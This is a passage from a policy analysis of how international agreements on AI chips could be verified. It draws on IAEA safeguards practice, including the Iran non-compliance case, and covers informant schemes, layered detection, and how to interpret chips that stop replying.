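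### Informants and intelligence

People who work at a hidden site know things that satellites cannot show. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates gathering information from people, through whistleblowers, interviews and spies, as highly feasible within a year because it needs no new technology.

In the United States, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report illegal chip exports. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, an informant whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. BIS would have to open a secure reporting platform within 120 days and start investigating credible reports within 60 days. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff who lawfully reported violations. When that article appeared, the Senate had passed the bill, but it still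 needed House approval and the President's signature.

In 2023 BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million over sales to Huawei, and a tip that led to a fine of that size could earn the informant $30 million to $90 million. But the informant would get nothing if the fined company was a shell that closed before paying. The scheme also pays for evidence of illegal exports, so it would not reward someone who reported a secret data centre full of Chinese-made chips.

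The chance of a leak depends on how many people know. If 200 people worked on a hidden site and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them did. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. The real chance might be much lower, because a government would choose staff it trusted and could threaten their families.

Intelligence agencies can act without the suspected State's permission, as they did before the IAEA learned of several hidden nuclear sites. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists serious drawbacks: the work is adversarial, its results are hard for outsiders to check, and its effectiveness is uncertain. An agency may also withhold what it knows to protect a source.

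### Baker's five layers

Baker's 2023 study contains the most optimistic estimate of what all these methods could achieve together. In an appendix, he describes a hypothetical agreement under which States declare every advanced AI chip and every machine that makes them. He concludes that any serious attempt to hold and use many chips at undeclared locations would face at least five layers of defence. He counts them this way:

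- At least two methods would detect each way of getting chips to a secret location. For diversion from a data centre, these are inspections of randomly chosen chips and video surveillance.
- At least two more would detect chips in use there, such as satellite images and monitoring of equipment purchases.
- Human sources would add another.

If each layer had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, all five would fail about 3 per cent of the time. Baker thinks some layers would have at least a 90 per cent chance. He tentatively calls the system highly reliable, but says he is not recommending it as policy.

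The count assumes that somebody has followed the chips since they left the factory. A chip that a smuggler took to an unregistered building in 2024 has evaded the first two layers. If each of the remaining three has a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, all three would fail one time in eight. If the building draws less than 10 megawatts, satellite images are of little use, and the other two layers would both fail one time in four. These odds also assume that the layers are independent, which is doubtful because a single intelligence agency might supply both the purchase records and the human sources. Most of the nuclear discoveries in Baker's own history depended on intelligence.

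Later researchers have kept parts of his argument. *How to Catch a GPU* agrees that tracking new chips looks workable while so few companies can make them. If the tracking succeeds, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement starts. But the paper finds that this search is the first part of verification to fail as smaller amounts of computing power start to matter.

Baker also revised the list himself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which he wrote with four colleagues in 2025, treats hidden data centres as a separate problem from false statements about known ones. It describes six layers of verification, three of which are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. The other three rely on features inside the chips or devices attached to them, and Baker and his colleagues expect that cheats could get around these until researchers make substantial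 progress. Satellite images and open sources are only supplements, because they are less robust.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful. It finds that States could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes requires States to install verification hardware in data centres, but they can do this only in the data centres they know about.

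Baker's claim is therefore plausible for chips made after an agreement begins, if every country with an advanced chip factory joins. For the millions of chips already sold, an authority would have to rely mainly on chipmakers' records and on people willing to talk.

### Why a silent chip proves nothing

On-chip attestation covers only chips whose owners connect them and whose makers share the information needed to check their signatures. A register could show every enrolled chip responding every day while a large cluster of unenrolled chips ran elsewhere.

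Suppose an authority thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a country is hiding a site with 10,000 undeclared accelerators. If all the declared chips reply correctly, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent, because they would reply the same way whether or not the site existed. Suppose the authority then searches satellite images and electricity records by a method that would find such a site 80 per cent of the time, and finds nothing. The estimate falls to about 2 per cent. If the country is good at concealment and the search has only a 30 per cent chance of finding such a site, the estimate falls only to about 7 per cent.

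A chip's failure to respond is evidence only if the authority knows which chips should respond, and for that it needs a list of serial numbers from each maker. For Huawei's accelerators, or any others whose maker supplies no such list, the authority would not know how many chips were missing.

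## Handling refusals and discrepancies, and stating a conclusion

An underweight cylinder, a uranium particle that no declared plant could have produced, and a chip that stops replying are all anomalies, but none proves cheating. The IAEA has a procedure for seeking an explanation and, if no good one comes, making a formal finding. The procedure begins with a question from the Agency's staff and can end at the UN Security Council, by which stage governments make the decisions.

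### From a question to the Security Council

Most discrepancies are resolved in the first few steps. Suppose an inspector finds 1,440 kilograms of uranium in a cylinder that the State declared at 1,500. IAEA staff ask the national authority to explain. The authority may discover that a clerk copied the wrong line, and send a corrected report. The staff check the correction against the shipper's figures as well as the cylinder, because otherwise a State could settle any query by changing its entry to match the inspector's finding. If they still have doubts, they can weigh the cylinder on another scale or send a sample to the laboratory.

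The Agency can do all this at declared sites under its ordinary inspection rights, but elsewhere it needs other powers. If the State has an Additional Protocol in force, staff can request complementary access. Otherwise the Director General can ask for a special inspection, which the model agreement allows when the State's information and explanations are not enough for the Agency to do its job. The two sides must consult at once, but inspectors can enter an extra location only if the State agrees. If it refuses, the Board of Governors can decide that access is "essential and urgent". The State must then grant access without delay, even if it is disputing the request.

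Special inspections are rare. Romania invited one in 1992, after its new government disclosed that the old regime had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium. North Korea refused one the next year. The Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011 without the Agency ever requesting one. A State with something to hide can always refuse, so a request is useful mainly because it turns vague non-cooperation into a refusal that the Director General can report.

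| Step | Who decides | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Question to the State | IAEA staff | Nothing |
| Explanation or corrected report | The State writes it; IAEA staff judge whether it is credible | The State may not answer |
| Repeat measurement at a declared site | IAEA staff | The State blocks entry, in breach of its agreement |
| Complementary access | IAEA staff | The State has no Additional Protocol in force |
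| Special inspection | The Director General asks; the Board can insist | The State refuses |
| Report to the Board | The Director General | Nothing |
| Finding of non-compliance | The Board's 35 member governments, by majority vote | Too few votes |
| Referral to the Security Council | The Board, usually in a second vote | Postponement |
| Sanctions or other measures | The Security Council | A veto by any of its five permanent members |

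Under the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, the Board must report any non-compliance it finds to the UN Security Council, but it has more freedom in deciding whether to make that finding. In 2004 it learned that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium and separated some plutonium. It expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. The same year it found Libya, which had just given up a weapons programme, in non-compliance and reported this to the Security Council for information only. There were reasons for leniency in both cases, but uneven treatment also gives the next State under investigation a reason to complain.

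### Iran's undeclared sites

Iran has gone through nearly every step of this procedure. In 2019 the Agency asked Iran to answer questions its evaluations had raised about possible undeclared material (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors used complementary access to visit three undeclared locations, Turquzabad in 2019 and Varamin and Marivan in 2020, and found particles of processed uranium at each. At a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, extensive clearance had left little to sample.

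In February 2021 Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol, which it had signed in 2003 but never ratified. It had been applying the protocol under a 2015 deal with six world powers that limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Iran said it stopped because the United States had left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. The IAEA lost complementary access at once, and it also lost access to the workshops that made and tested centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran later removed the Agency's monitoring equipment, and by May 2025 the Agency had lost continuity of knowledge on centrifuge production, according to a summary of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

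The Agency kept asking about the four sites. In November 2024 the Board asked the Director General for a full assessment, which he delivered on 31 May 2025. He concluded that three of them, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan, had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had then stored material or heavily contaminated equipment from the programme at the fourth, Turquzabad, between 2009 and 2018, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025).

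Iran answered, in a response the IAEA circulated to its members, that its security services had found new clues that saboteurs had contaminated the sites. It added that the NPT does not prohibit enrichment to 60 per cent, which is true but doesn't bear on undeclared material. Sabotage could explain a few stray particles in one place, but it is a weaker explanation for traces at several sites that the Agency has linked to each other. UN News (2025) reports that Rafael Grossi, the Director General, told the Board that Iran had offered nothing technically credible after years of talks.

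On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material constituted non-compliance. In the same resolution, it found that the Agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board did not refer Iran to the Security Council; a referral would take a second resolution. In Iran's earlier case, the Board found non-compliance in 2005 and made the referral in 2006, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*.

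### The attacks, and a plant nobody has inspected

That same day, Iran told the Agency about a new plant, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. The Agency asked to see it immediately and Iran agreed. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next morning, and the Agency cancelled the visit.

No inspector has been there since. In its June 2026 report to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, the IAEA wrote that it did not know the plant's precise location. Iran had told the Agency in February that the plant had been attacked, but did not say whether there was uranium inside.

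The Agency might have known more if Iran had not stopped applying modified Code 3.1 in February 2021. This rule obliges a State to send design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Under the older rule, a State need only send it 180 days before nuclear material arrives, when the plant may be nearly finished. The Agency maintains that Iran cannot drop the newer rule on its own.

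The United States joined the attacks on 22 June 2025 and hit three sites. By the end of the month the Agency had withdrawn all its inspectors. Its access since then has come in fragments:

| Period | Where inspectors could go in Iran |
|---|---|
| February 2021 to 12 June 2025 | Declared nuclear facilities, but no undeclared places or centrifuge workshops |
| 13 June to late August 2025 | Nowhere |
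| Late August 2025 to February 2026 | The Bushehr power station, then other undamaged sites; none of the bombed ones |
| 28 February to the end of May 2026 | Nowhere, after new American and Israeli attacks |
| June and September 2026 | Bushehr only, for a few days each time |

Iran cooperated in part. By late February 2026 it had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once since the 2025 attacks, except a power station in early construction that held no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). But the most dangerous material had not been at those undamaged sites.

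### What the figure of 440.9 kilograms means now

The Agency last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, as of 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. Agency staff estimated the other 8 kilograms from information Iran provided and the plants' past operating records.

This was a good estimate on the day. At 60 per cent enrichment, the whole stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The 8 kilograms that nobody had verified contain about 5 kilograms of uranium-235, a fifth of one significant quantity, so even a large mistake in that part would have changed the estimate little.

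The figure is now weak because it is old. The Agency told Iran in July 2025 that a check was already overdue under its one-month goal, and by the November 2026 Board meeting the Agency had not checked the uranium for seventeen months. During that time the uranium could have stayed where it was, or bombs could have destroyed or buried it. Iran could also have moved some of it, enriched it further or turned it into metal.

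There has been little evidence since then. In February 2026 the Agency reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The vehicles could have been clearing rubble, reinforcing the entrance or taking cylinders away. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the Agency believes more than 200 kilograms remains at one site. The Agency has not measured this amount, and its estimate leaves the location of up to 240 kilograms unknown.

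The book inventory still shows 440.9 kilograms because nobody has reported a change. The Agency cannot calculate material unaccounted for because it has no new physical inventory to subtract. Iran had 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, and anyone who writes that it "has" that amount now is quoting the book inventory. The figure is still a useful baseline for how much material inspectors should look for, at what enrichment and in which stores. The Agency has no current or earlier figure for the Isfahan plant.

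### Fifteen months from finding to referral

The Board waited almost fifteen months before reporting Iran to the Security Council. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States list the five meetings, from June 2025 to June 2026, at which it did not report Iran. They argue that the Board had a legal duty to report but delayed to give Iran time, and that Iran used the time to cooperate less.

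On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Some accounts, including the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), date the finding of non-compliance to June 2026, but the Board had made that finding a year earlier and recalled it in its June 2026 resolution.

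The referral is unlikely to change much. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed a series of sanctions. Russia and China, which can veto any new measure, now reject the referral as having no legal basis. The Council's old resolutions had already come back into force in September 2025, although Iran considers them void. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), called the referral "an exercise in futility". The sponsors were right that the Board's duty to report means little if the Board can postpone it forever. But they waited more than a year, which used up diplomatic patience, and the uranium became harder to trace in that time.

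### Iran's reasons

Iran denies that it has breached its agreement and blames the impasse on the attacks. In the summer of 2025 it passed a law suspending cooperation, citing the Agency's failure to condemn the strikes and its own safety concerns, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Its ambassador in Vienna told the Board in September 2026 that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". By November it held that inspections could not resume until the American military threat had gone, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Russia and China supported that condition in a joint statement with Iran at the November Board.

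According to ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an Iranian account, Iran also fears that inspections would help an enemy choose its targets, because its officials believe the United States sees inspectors' data. They point out that Israel attacked a day after the finding of non-compliance, and that the 2026 war began a day after the Agency reported renewed activity near bombed sites.

Grossi answered in a letter of February 2026 that Iran could not make legally required cooperation conditional on the removal of threats. The Western governments add in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026) that the Agency sees no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out.

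Iran has some reason to fear reporting the location of its surviving uranium, because the report would be valuable to anyone planning to bomb it and the Agency can't guarantee that nobody will. But that argument covers only the period since June 2025. It doesn't explain the uranium particles that inspectors found in 2019 and 2020, and it is a poor excuse for withholding information about undamaged sites whose locations are already well known.

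### "Diversion found" and "not able to conclude"

On 13 November 2026 the Agency reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News. This statement describes the state of the Agency's evidence, though readers can easily mistake it for an accusation. It would be equally true if Iran had diverted nothing.

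| Finding | Evidence it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No indication of diversion | Inspectors made adequate checks and found nothing wrong | The normal yearly conclusion on declared material |
| Not able to conclude that there was no diversion | They could not make adequate checks | Iran's declared material, November 2026 |
| Non-compliance | The State broke a particular obligation | Iran's lack of cooperation over undeclared sites, June 2025 |
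| Diversion | Evidence that the State removed material from peaceful use | The Agency has made no such finding about the 440.9 kilograms |

Iran could resolve either finding without resolving the other. If it opened the Isfahan tunnels and showed inspectors every cylinder, it would remove the doubt about diversion but still owe an explanation for Varamin.

If a State refuses to let inspectors in, the Board can still report it to the Security Council. The Board has to find only that the Agency cannot verify that there was no diversion, not that diversion took place. If it had to prove diversion first, a State that had diverted uranium would be better off refusing inspections, because inspectors would never obtain the proof.

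However, the same words can describe a State whose sites are under attack and a State that is hiding something, so the Agency needs to give the reason with the finding, as it did for Ukraine. The wording also needs a date and a method. "Inspectors verified 432.9 kilograms in the period up to 12 June 2025 and have verified none since" is much harder to misread than "the stockpile is unverified".

### Rebuilding a baseline after a gap

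When inspectors lose continuity of knowledge, they have to establish a new baseline, compare it with the old one and account for the difference, because restarting the cameras does not restore that continuity. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) sets out the first stages of this process for Iran.

1. Iran sends a special report, which a State owes when unusual events may have led to a loss of nuclear material. It covers the enriched uranium and the condition of the damaged plants.
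2. It updates the design information, because a bombed building may have new entrances or no longer contain what the drawings show.
3. The two sides agree how inspectors will enter safely and check the report.
4. Inspectors identify, weigh and measure what they find, then put seals and cameras back.

Iran accepted much of this in September 2025, in an agreement that Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister signed in Cairo. Iran promised to report on the damaged sites as soon as possible. On 20 November 2025 the Board passed a new resolution demanding information, and that same day Iran declared the agreement terminated.

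The hardest part would be resolving any discrepancy the measurements revealed. If, for example, inspectors found only 400 of the 440.9 kilograms, the missing 40.9 would contain about 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. Iran might say that an explosion had burst the cylinders. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air and settles on surfaces as a powder, so inspectors could look for it in the rubble. If they could measure the uranium there to within 25 per cent, the uncertainty the Agency expects for stored waste at a working plant, their estimate could be off by 10 kilograms, and they might never know whether somebody had taken a few kilograms.

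Inspectors could therefore end up with a sound figure for the current inventory but permanent doubt about the gap in 2025. They should report the two separately, so that a State can regain a clean conclusion about its current inventory without the Agency claiming to know what happened during the gap.

Inspectors could reduce the damage by sealing the tunnel entrances first, before anyone had agreed how to dig out the cylinders. That would at least stop the gap from growing. They would not need to remeasure any containers whose old Agency seals were still intact. In November 2026 Grossi proposed "technical and gradual measures" towards the inspectors' return, but he did not say publicly what they would be.

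Centrifuges may be a better guide to chips than uranium is, because they are machines that inspectors can count and that can go anywhere once they leave the workshop. The Agency has not seen Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, and no measurement of a centrifuge hall today could show how many machines Iran has made since. Inspectors would have to work from production records, purchases of special steel and carbon fibre, and interviews. An authority that lost sight of a chip factory for five years would face the same problem, but would check shipping files and silicon wafer supplies instead of steel purchases.

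Data centres would be easier to check after a loss of access. If a flood or a war cut off a site for three months, the holder could file a fresh list, and inspectors could compare its serial numbers with the last verified list and test a random sample of chips. They could then tell which chips were still there, but not what those chips had computed in the meantime, unless somebody had preserved the logs.

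### When a chip contradicts its record

The particles at undeclared sites contradicted Iran's declaration, while the loss of access to the bombed plants left the Agency with no new evidence either way. Similarly, a chip may give a reply that conflicts with its register entry, or it may not reply at all, and an authority should handle the two cases differently.

Suppose the register places a chip in Johor, Malaysia, but a server in Frankfurt receives its signed reply in 4 milliseconds. Whatever signed the reply must be within about 400 kilometres of Frankfurt by fibre, so somebody has moved the chip or copied its key. Staff should still start by asking the owner, who may have moved the chip and forgotten to report it. A correction should come with evidence such as a shipping document, and staff should watch for companies that correct their records only when asked.

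The authority also has to decide how much to reveal in its question. The IAEA gave Iran detailed information on what had prompted its questions about the undeclared sites, and letting the accused see the evidence is fair. But a smuggler who learns that the chip's reply came from near Frankfurt can prepare a story to explain that location. The authority could first ask where the chip has been since its last verified date, record the answer, and then disclose the reply's timing before making any finding.

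### Most silent chips are innocent

Silence is much more common than contradiction, and the numbers make it hard to interpret. Assume a register of 1,000,000 chips. Each month 5,000 of them stop replying for harmless reasons, such as repairs, network faults or a move to a storeroom. Another 200 stop because somebody has diverted them. The share of silent chips that are diverted is:

200 ÷ (5,000 + 200) = 3.8 per cent

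In this example, every diverted chip raises an alarm, but more than 96 per cent of alarms are false. If the authority treated silence as a breach, it would wrongly accuse the holders of 25 chips for every chip that was diverted. If it visited each chip that raised an alarm, it would have 62,400 cases a year, about 34 times the number of end-use checks that BIS made for all kinds of exports in fiscal year 2025.

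The authority can do better by starting with checks that take little effort. Suppose the owner has 7 days to produce a repair ticket or reconnect the chip. Assume this clears 90 per cent of the harmless cases, but also 10 per cent of the diverted chips because of false paperwork. In the remaining cases, the owner has another 14 days to show the chip on a live video call, where an auditor sends it a fresh challenge. Assume this step clears the same percentages of the remaining harmless cases and diverted chips.

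| Stage | Harmless cases left | Diverted chips left | Share diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stops replying | 5,000 | 200 | 3.8% |
| After the owner's explanation | 500 | 180 | 26% |
| After the video check | 50 | 162 | 76% |

For a chip that remains unexplained, each stage multiplies the odds of diversion by nine, because a diverted chip is nine times as likely as a harmless one to remain unexplained. Inspectors then have 212 chips to visit instead of 5,200, though about one in four of the 212 has an innocent owner.

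The two checks together miss 38 diverted chips each month, or 19 per cent. The real losses could be higher, because this calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, and a smuggler who can forge a repair ticket may also be good at staging a video call. Inspectors should therefore recheck a random tenth of the explanations they have accepted. If a company filed 20 false explanations, inspectors would have an 88 per cent chance of rechecking at least one.

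The result also depends heavily on the amount of smuggling. If smugglers diverted only 20 chips a month, the share after both stages would be about 24 per cent, not 76. An authority can't know the true rate in advance, so it can't treat a fixed number of failed checks as proof.

The authority can learn more from a pattern of silent chips than from a single one. A holder of 1,000 chips would expect about five to go silent in a normal month. If 200 went silent within a week, separate breakdowns could not explain it, though a power cut or a relocation could. The authority should phone that holder the same day instead of waiting a week. If chips of one model went silent at hundreds of companies on the same night, the authority should first suspect a faulty software update.

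### Deadlines, a duty to explain, and "not verified"

The stages only work if each has a deadline. Allowing seven days for an explanation, 14 for a video check and 30 for a visit adds up to 51 days. That is tolerable for a single chip, but it is more than half of a 90-day training run. For a missing batch large enough to matter by itself, the whole sequence should take no more than about a week.

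Owners should also be required to explain missing chips. Otherwise, the authority would have to prove that a chip had gone to a forbidden buyer when its only evidence was that nobody could find the chip, and a smuggler's best response would be to say nothing. With this requirement, the authority need only show that it asked for an explanation and that the owner missed the deadline without good reason. Honest owners must be able to comply, so a company that promptly reports a theft, with a police report and the serial numbers, has met the requirement even if the chips are never found.

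This leaves cases where the owner has cooperated and the authority still doesn't know. If "compliant" and "in breach" were the only findings, it would have to clear missing chips or punish people for fires and floods. It needs something in between:

| Finding | What the authority knows | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Verified on a stated date | A check on that date matched the record | None |
| Not verified | It has asked and cannot confirm where the chip is, whatever the reason | Further checks; possibly a hold on new purchases |
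| Breach | The owner filed something false, or missed a deadline without good reason | Penalties |
| Diverted | Evidence puts the chip with a forbidden holder or in a forbidden place | Enforcement against those responsible |

In the example, the authority could report at the end of its checks that 994,800 of the 1,000,000 registered chips had replied, that it had accepted explanations for another 4,988, and that the remaining 212 were unverified and awaiting a visit. It should not add that 99.98 per cent of chips were where they should be, because some of the accepted explanations are false.

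"Not verified" must also have a time limit, or it will be used to put off awkward cases. The Board could put off referring Iran at five meetings because no rule set a date. A chip authority could require its staff to send every case still open after, say, 90 days to the body that makes its formal findings. That body could decide to wait longer, but it would have to vote to do so, publish its reasons and set a new date.

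## Deciding who declares, who verifies and by what authority

The IAEA has no police, and its inspectors enter a plant because the government has agreed to let them in. Its Board could find Iran in non-compliance only because Iran had signed an agreement that gives the Board that role. No treaty gives any international body similar powers over AI chips, so anyone designing a chip register has to decide who would hold those powers.

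### What gives IAEA checks their force

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972) is the model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements. Each agreement takes effect when the State notifies the Agency that it has met its own legal requirements, and lasts as long as the State remains in the NPT. A government can cancel inspections only by leaving the treaty, which requires three months' notice and an explanation to the UN Security Council.

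The model text also limits how long a State can draw out a dispute. Three arbitrators settle most disputes about what the agreement means. Each side picks one, and those two choose the third. If one side has not picked an arbitrator within 30 days, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. But a State cannot seek arbitration over a Board finding that the Agency is unable to verify that there was no diversion. A chip agreement would need the same exclusion, because a company could finish a training run before the arbitrators were chosen.

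Each State must run its own system of accounting for nuclear material. The Agency must make full use of that system and avoid duplicating it, but must also make independent measurements and observations. Article 7 of Iran's published agreement sets out this requirement in almost the same words. The division of labour suits both sides because a national regulator can fine a factory or demand its invoices, which the Agency can't do, and the Agency has no reason to protect the factory. A national chip authority would need similar legal powers over data centres, resellers and repair depots before an international inspector had anything to check.

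Inspectors work for the Agency, and its Statute forbids them to take instructions from any government. They also have legal immunity for their official work. The weak point is that a State must consent to each inspector. If it objects to one, the Agency must propose another, and the Board becomes involved only when repeated refusals impede inspections. In September 2023 Iran used this right to exclude several of the Agency's most experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group assigned to the country, according to Grossi. A chip agreement could cap refusals or require each State to approve a long list of inspectors in advance.

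### Who pays the inspectors

Under the model text, the State pays for its own accounting and the Agency pays for its inspections, including extra measurements or samples that inspectors request. A factory therefore can't save money by discouraging a second sample, and inspectors don't depend on the factory for their fees. Some chip proposals would let companies hire their own auditors, who lack this protection because a strict auditor may lose the client. An authority could reduce the problem by assigning the auditors and paying them from a common fund.

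The common fund is vulnerable to late payments, such as those by the United States and China. A levy on new chips would provide steadier income. At $30 on each $30,000 accelerator, sales of five million a year would raise $150 million, roughly the IAEA's regular safeguards budget of a few years ago. But income would fall with chip sales, and a State whose manufacturers stayed outside the scheme would contribute nothing.

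Staff could be the larger expense. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. Three hundred inspectors would cost $30 million at $100,000 each, but $150 million, the whole levy, at $500,000 each. This is a serious problem for a body that has to judge what an AI model can do, but much less of one for a register, because inspectors don't need to know how to train a model to open servers, read serial numbers and compare them with invoices.

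### States with lighter obligations

A State can qualify for a small quantities protocol if it has no nuclear material in a facility and holds less than set limits, including 10 tonnes of natural uranium. That limit equals one significant quantity, so the original protocol could leave enough uranium for a weapon outside routine checks. The Board closed this gap for new protocols in 2005, but it could not rewrite agreements that States had already signed. By September 2023, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), 78 States had the revised text in force. Saudi Arabia, which plans to build nuclear power stations, announced that month that it would give up its old protocol. The IAEA counted 86 States with the revised text by the end of June 2025, and six had changed or rescinded their old protocols in the previous year, two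 decades after the Board's decision. An exemption for small chip holders should expire unless the authority renews it, and should never remove the authority's right to check.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains an exemption of this kind. The draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, would let groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents stay outside monitored facilities. At 35 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take almost six years to do 10^24 operations, the level at which the draft prohibits training. But they would reach 10^22, the level above which training needs approval, in three weeks. If slow connections did not reduce their combined speed, 24 such groups could reach the prohibited level in 90 days. The draft's limit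 on group size therefore works only if small groups have difficulty working together, and the same uncertainty arose over splitting a hidden cluster among several buildings.

The larger exceptions are for the States with the most nuclear weapons material. The five nuclear-weapon States make voluntary offers. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* also lists item-specific agreements for States outside the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan have these agreements, which cover only particular plants or supplies.

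Nuclear Engineering International reports that, for the five nuclear-weapon States, the IAEA concludes each year that material in the selected facilities stayed in peaceful activities or that the State withdrew it from safeguards as its agreement allows. A State with a similar agreement for chips could take a cluster off the list before using it for a forbidden purpose. Item-specific agreements are closer to existing chip controls because their obligations attach to particular goods, as they do under an export licence.

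The United States and Britain made their voluntary offers to accept checks on civil plants because West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries complained in the 1960s that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their competitors'. A chip treaty that copied this arrangement would exempt the United States and China, which hold most of the world's AI chips.

States without nuclear weapons also have an exception, which lets them withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the NPT does not forbid, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor. The State must promise not to use the material for weapons, agree with the Agency on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply, and keep it informed of the total quantity and composition. The Agency learns no military secrets, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. Armed forces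 will want something similar for their data centres. A chip agreement that allowed this should at least require a declared total and a check of serial numbers when the chips return, though nobody would know what the chips had been used for in the meantime.

### Three ways to check chips

A single State can check its own exports, manufacturers can check their customers, or a treaty body can check States. The first two arrangements already exist in part.

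| | One State checks its exports by licence | Manufacturers check their customers | A treaty body checks States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | The exporter, using what the buyer tells it | The customer, to the manufacturer | Each State, from its companies' reports |
| Who could falsify both record and attestation | The manufacturer, alone or on its government's orders | The manufacturer | A State working with a chipmaker it controls |
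| Access abroad | Only if the host government allows it | Whatever the sales contract allows | Whatever the treaty allows, in every member State |
| Why a rival State might accept | It wants the chips | It wants the chips, and no foreign officials need to visit | Its rival accepts the same checks |
| Why it might refuse | The checking State does not open its own data centres | The company has to obey a foreign government | Inspectors might learn secrets |

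Under the licensing arrangement, a buyer or reseller can lie about where chips are going but cannot fake a signed reply without the secret key. The manufacturer usually could fake one, because it installs the keys and keeps the sales records. That is a small risk for the American government, which can prosecute Nvidia. The risk looks greater to the Chinese government, whose internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

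The authority to check exports abroad comes from control of supply. Under a policy in place since October 2022, if a government prevents an end-use check for 60 days, BIS can put the company concerned on a list that restricts its purchases. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List. This works only while the buyer needs American chips. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, points out that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year of tighter American controls. SMIC also makes AI accelerators for Huawei.

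Manufacturers can act faster than governments. One company can write the same inspection clause into contracts in fifty countries and withhold sales or technical support from customers that refuse it. But it can check only its own chips, and customers that object may buy from a competitor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining customer checks, a global chip registry, custody records and location checks after sale, and argues that without clear rules, a verifier cannot tell what counts as a breach. For example, a manufacturer might discover that a cluster has moved from Malaysia to Indonesia, but the move is a violation only if a contract or an export rule prohibits it.

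A treaty body could draw on both sources while keeping its own inspectors, but a State could still deceive it. For example, a government could order its chipmaker to put the same secret key in two chips. One could sit in a declared data centre and answer every challenge while the other ran at a hidden site. Inspectors who opened the declared server would find the right chip with a valid record. To prevent this, the body would need staff in the factory when each chip received its key, or chips that generate their own keys internally by a method outside experts had tested.

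The IAEA is evidence that rivals can create a common verifier. Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that it was founded in 1957, during a tense phase of the Cold War. But the United States and the Soviet Union built a system that mainly checked other countries. A system for AI chips would require the United States and China to accept checks on themselves, which is harder.

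Brazil and Argentina are a better precedent in this respect. Both had secret nuclear programmes, and in 1991 they created a joint agency through which each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects both countries. However, neither had built a weapon, and both governments wanted to end their rivalry.

### What arms control treaties suggest

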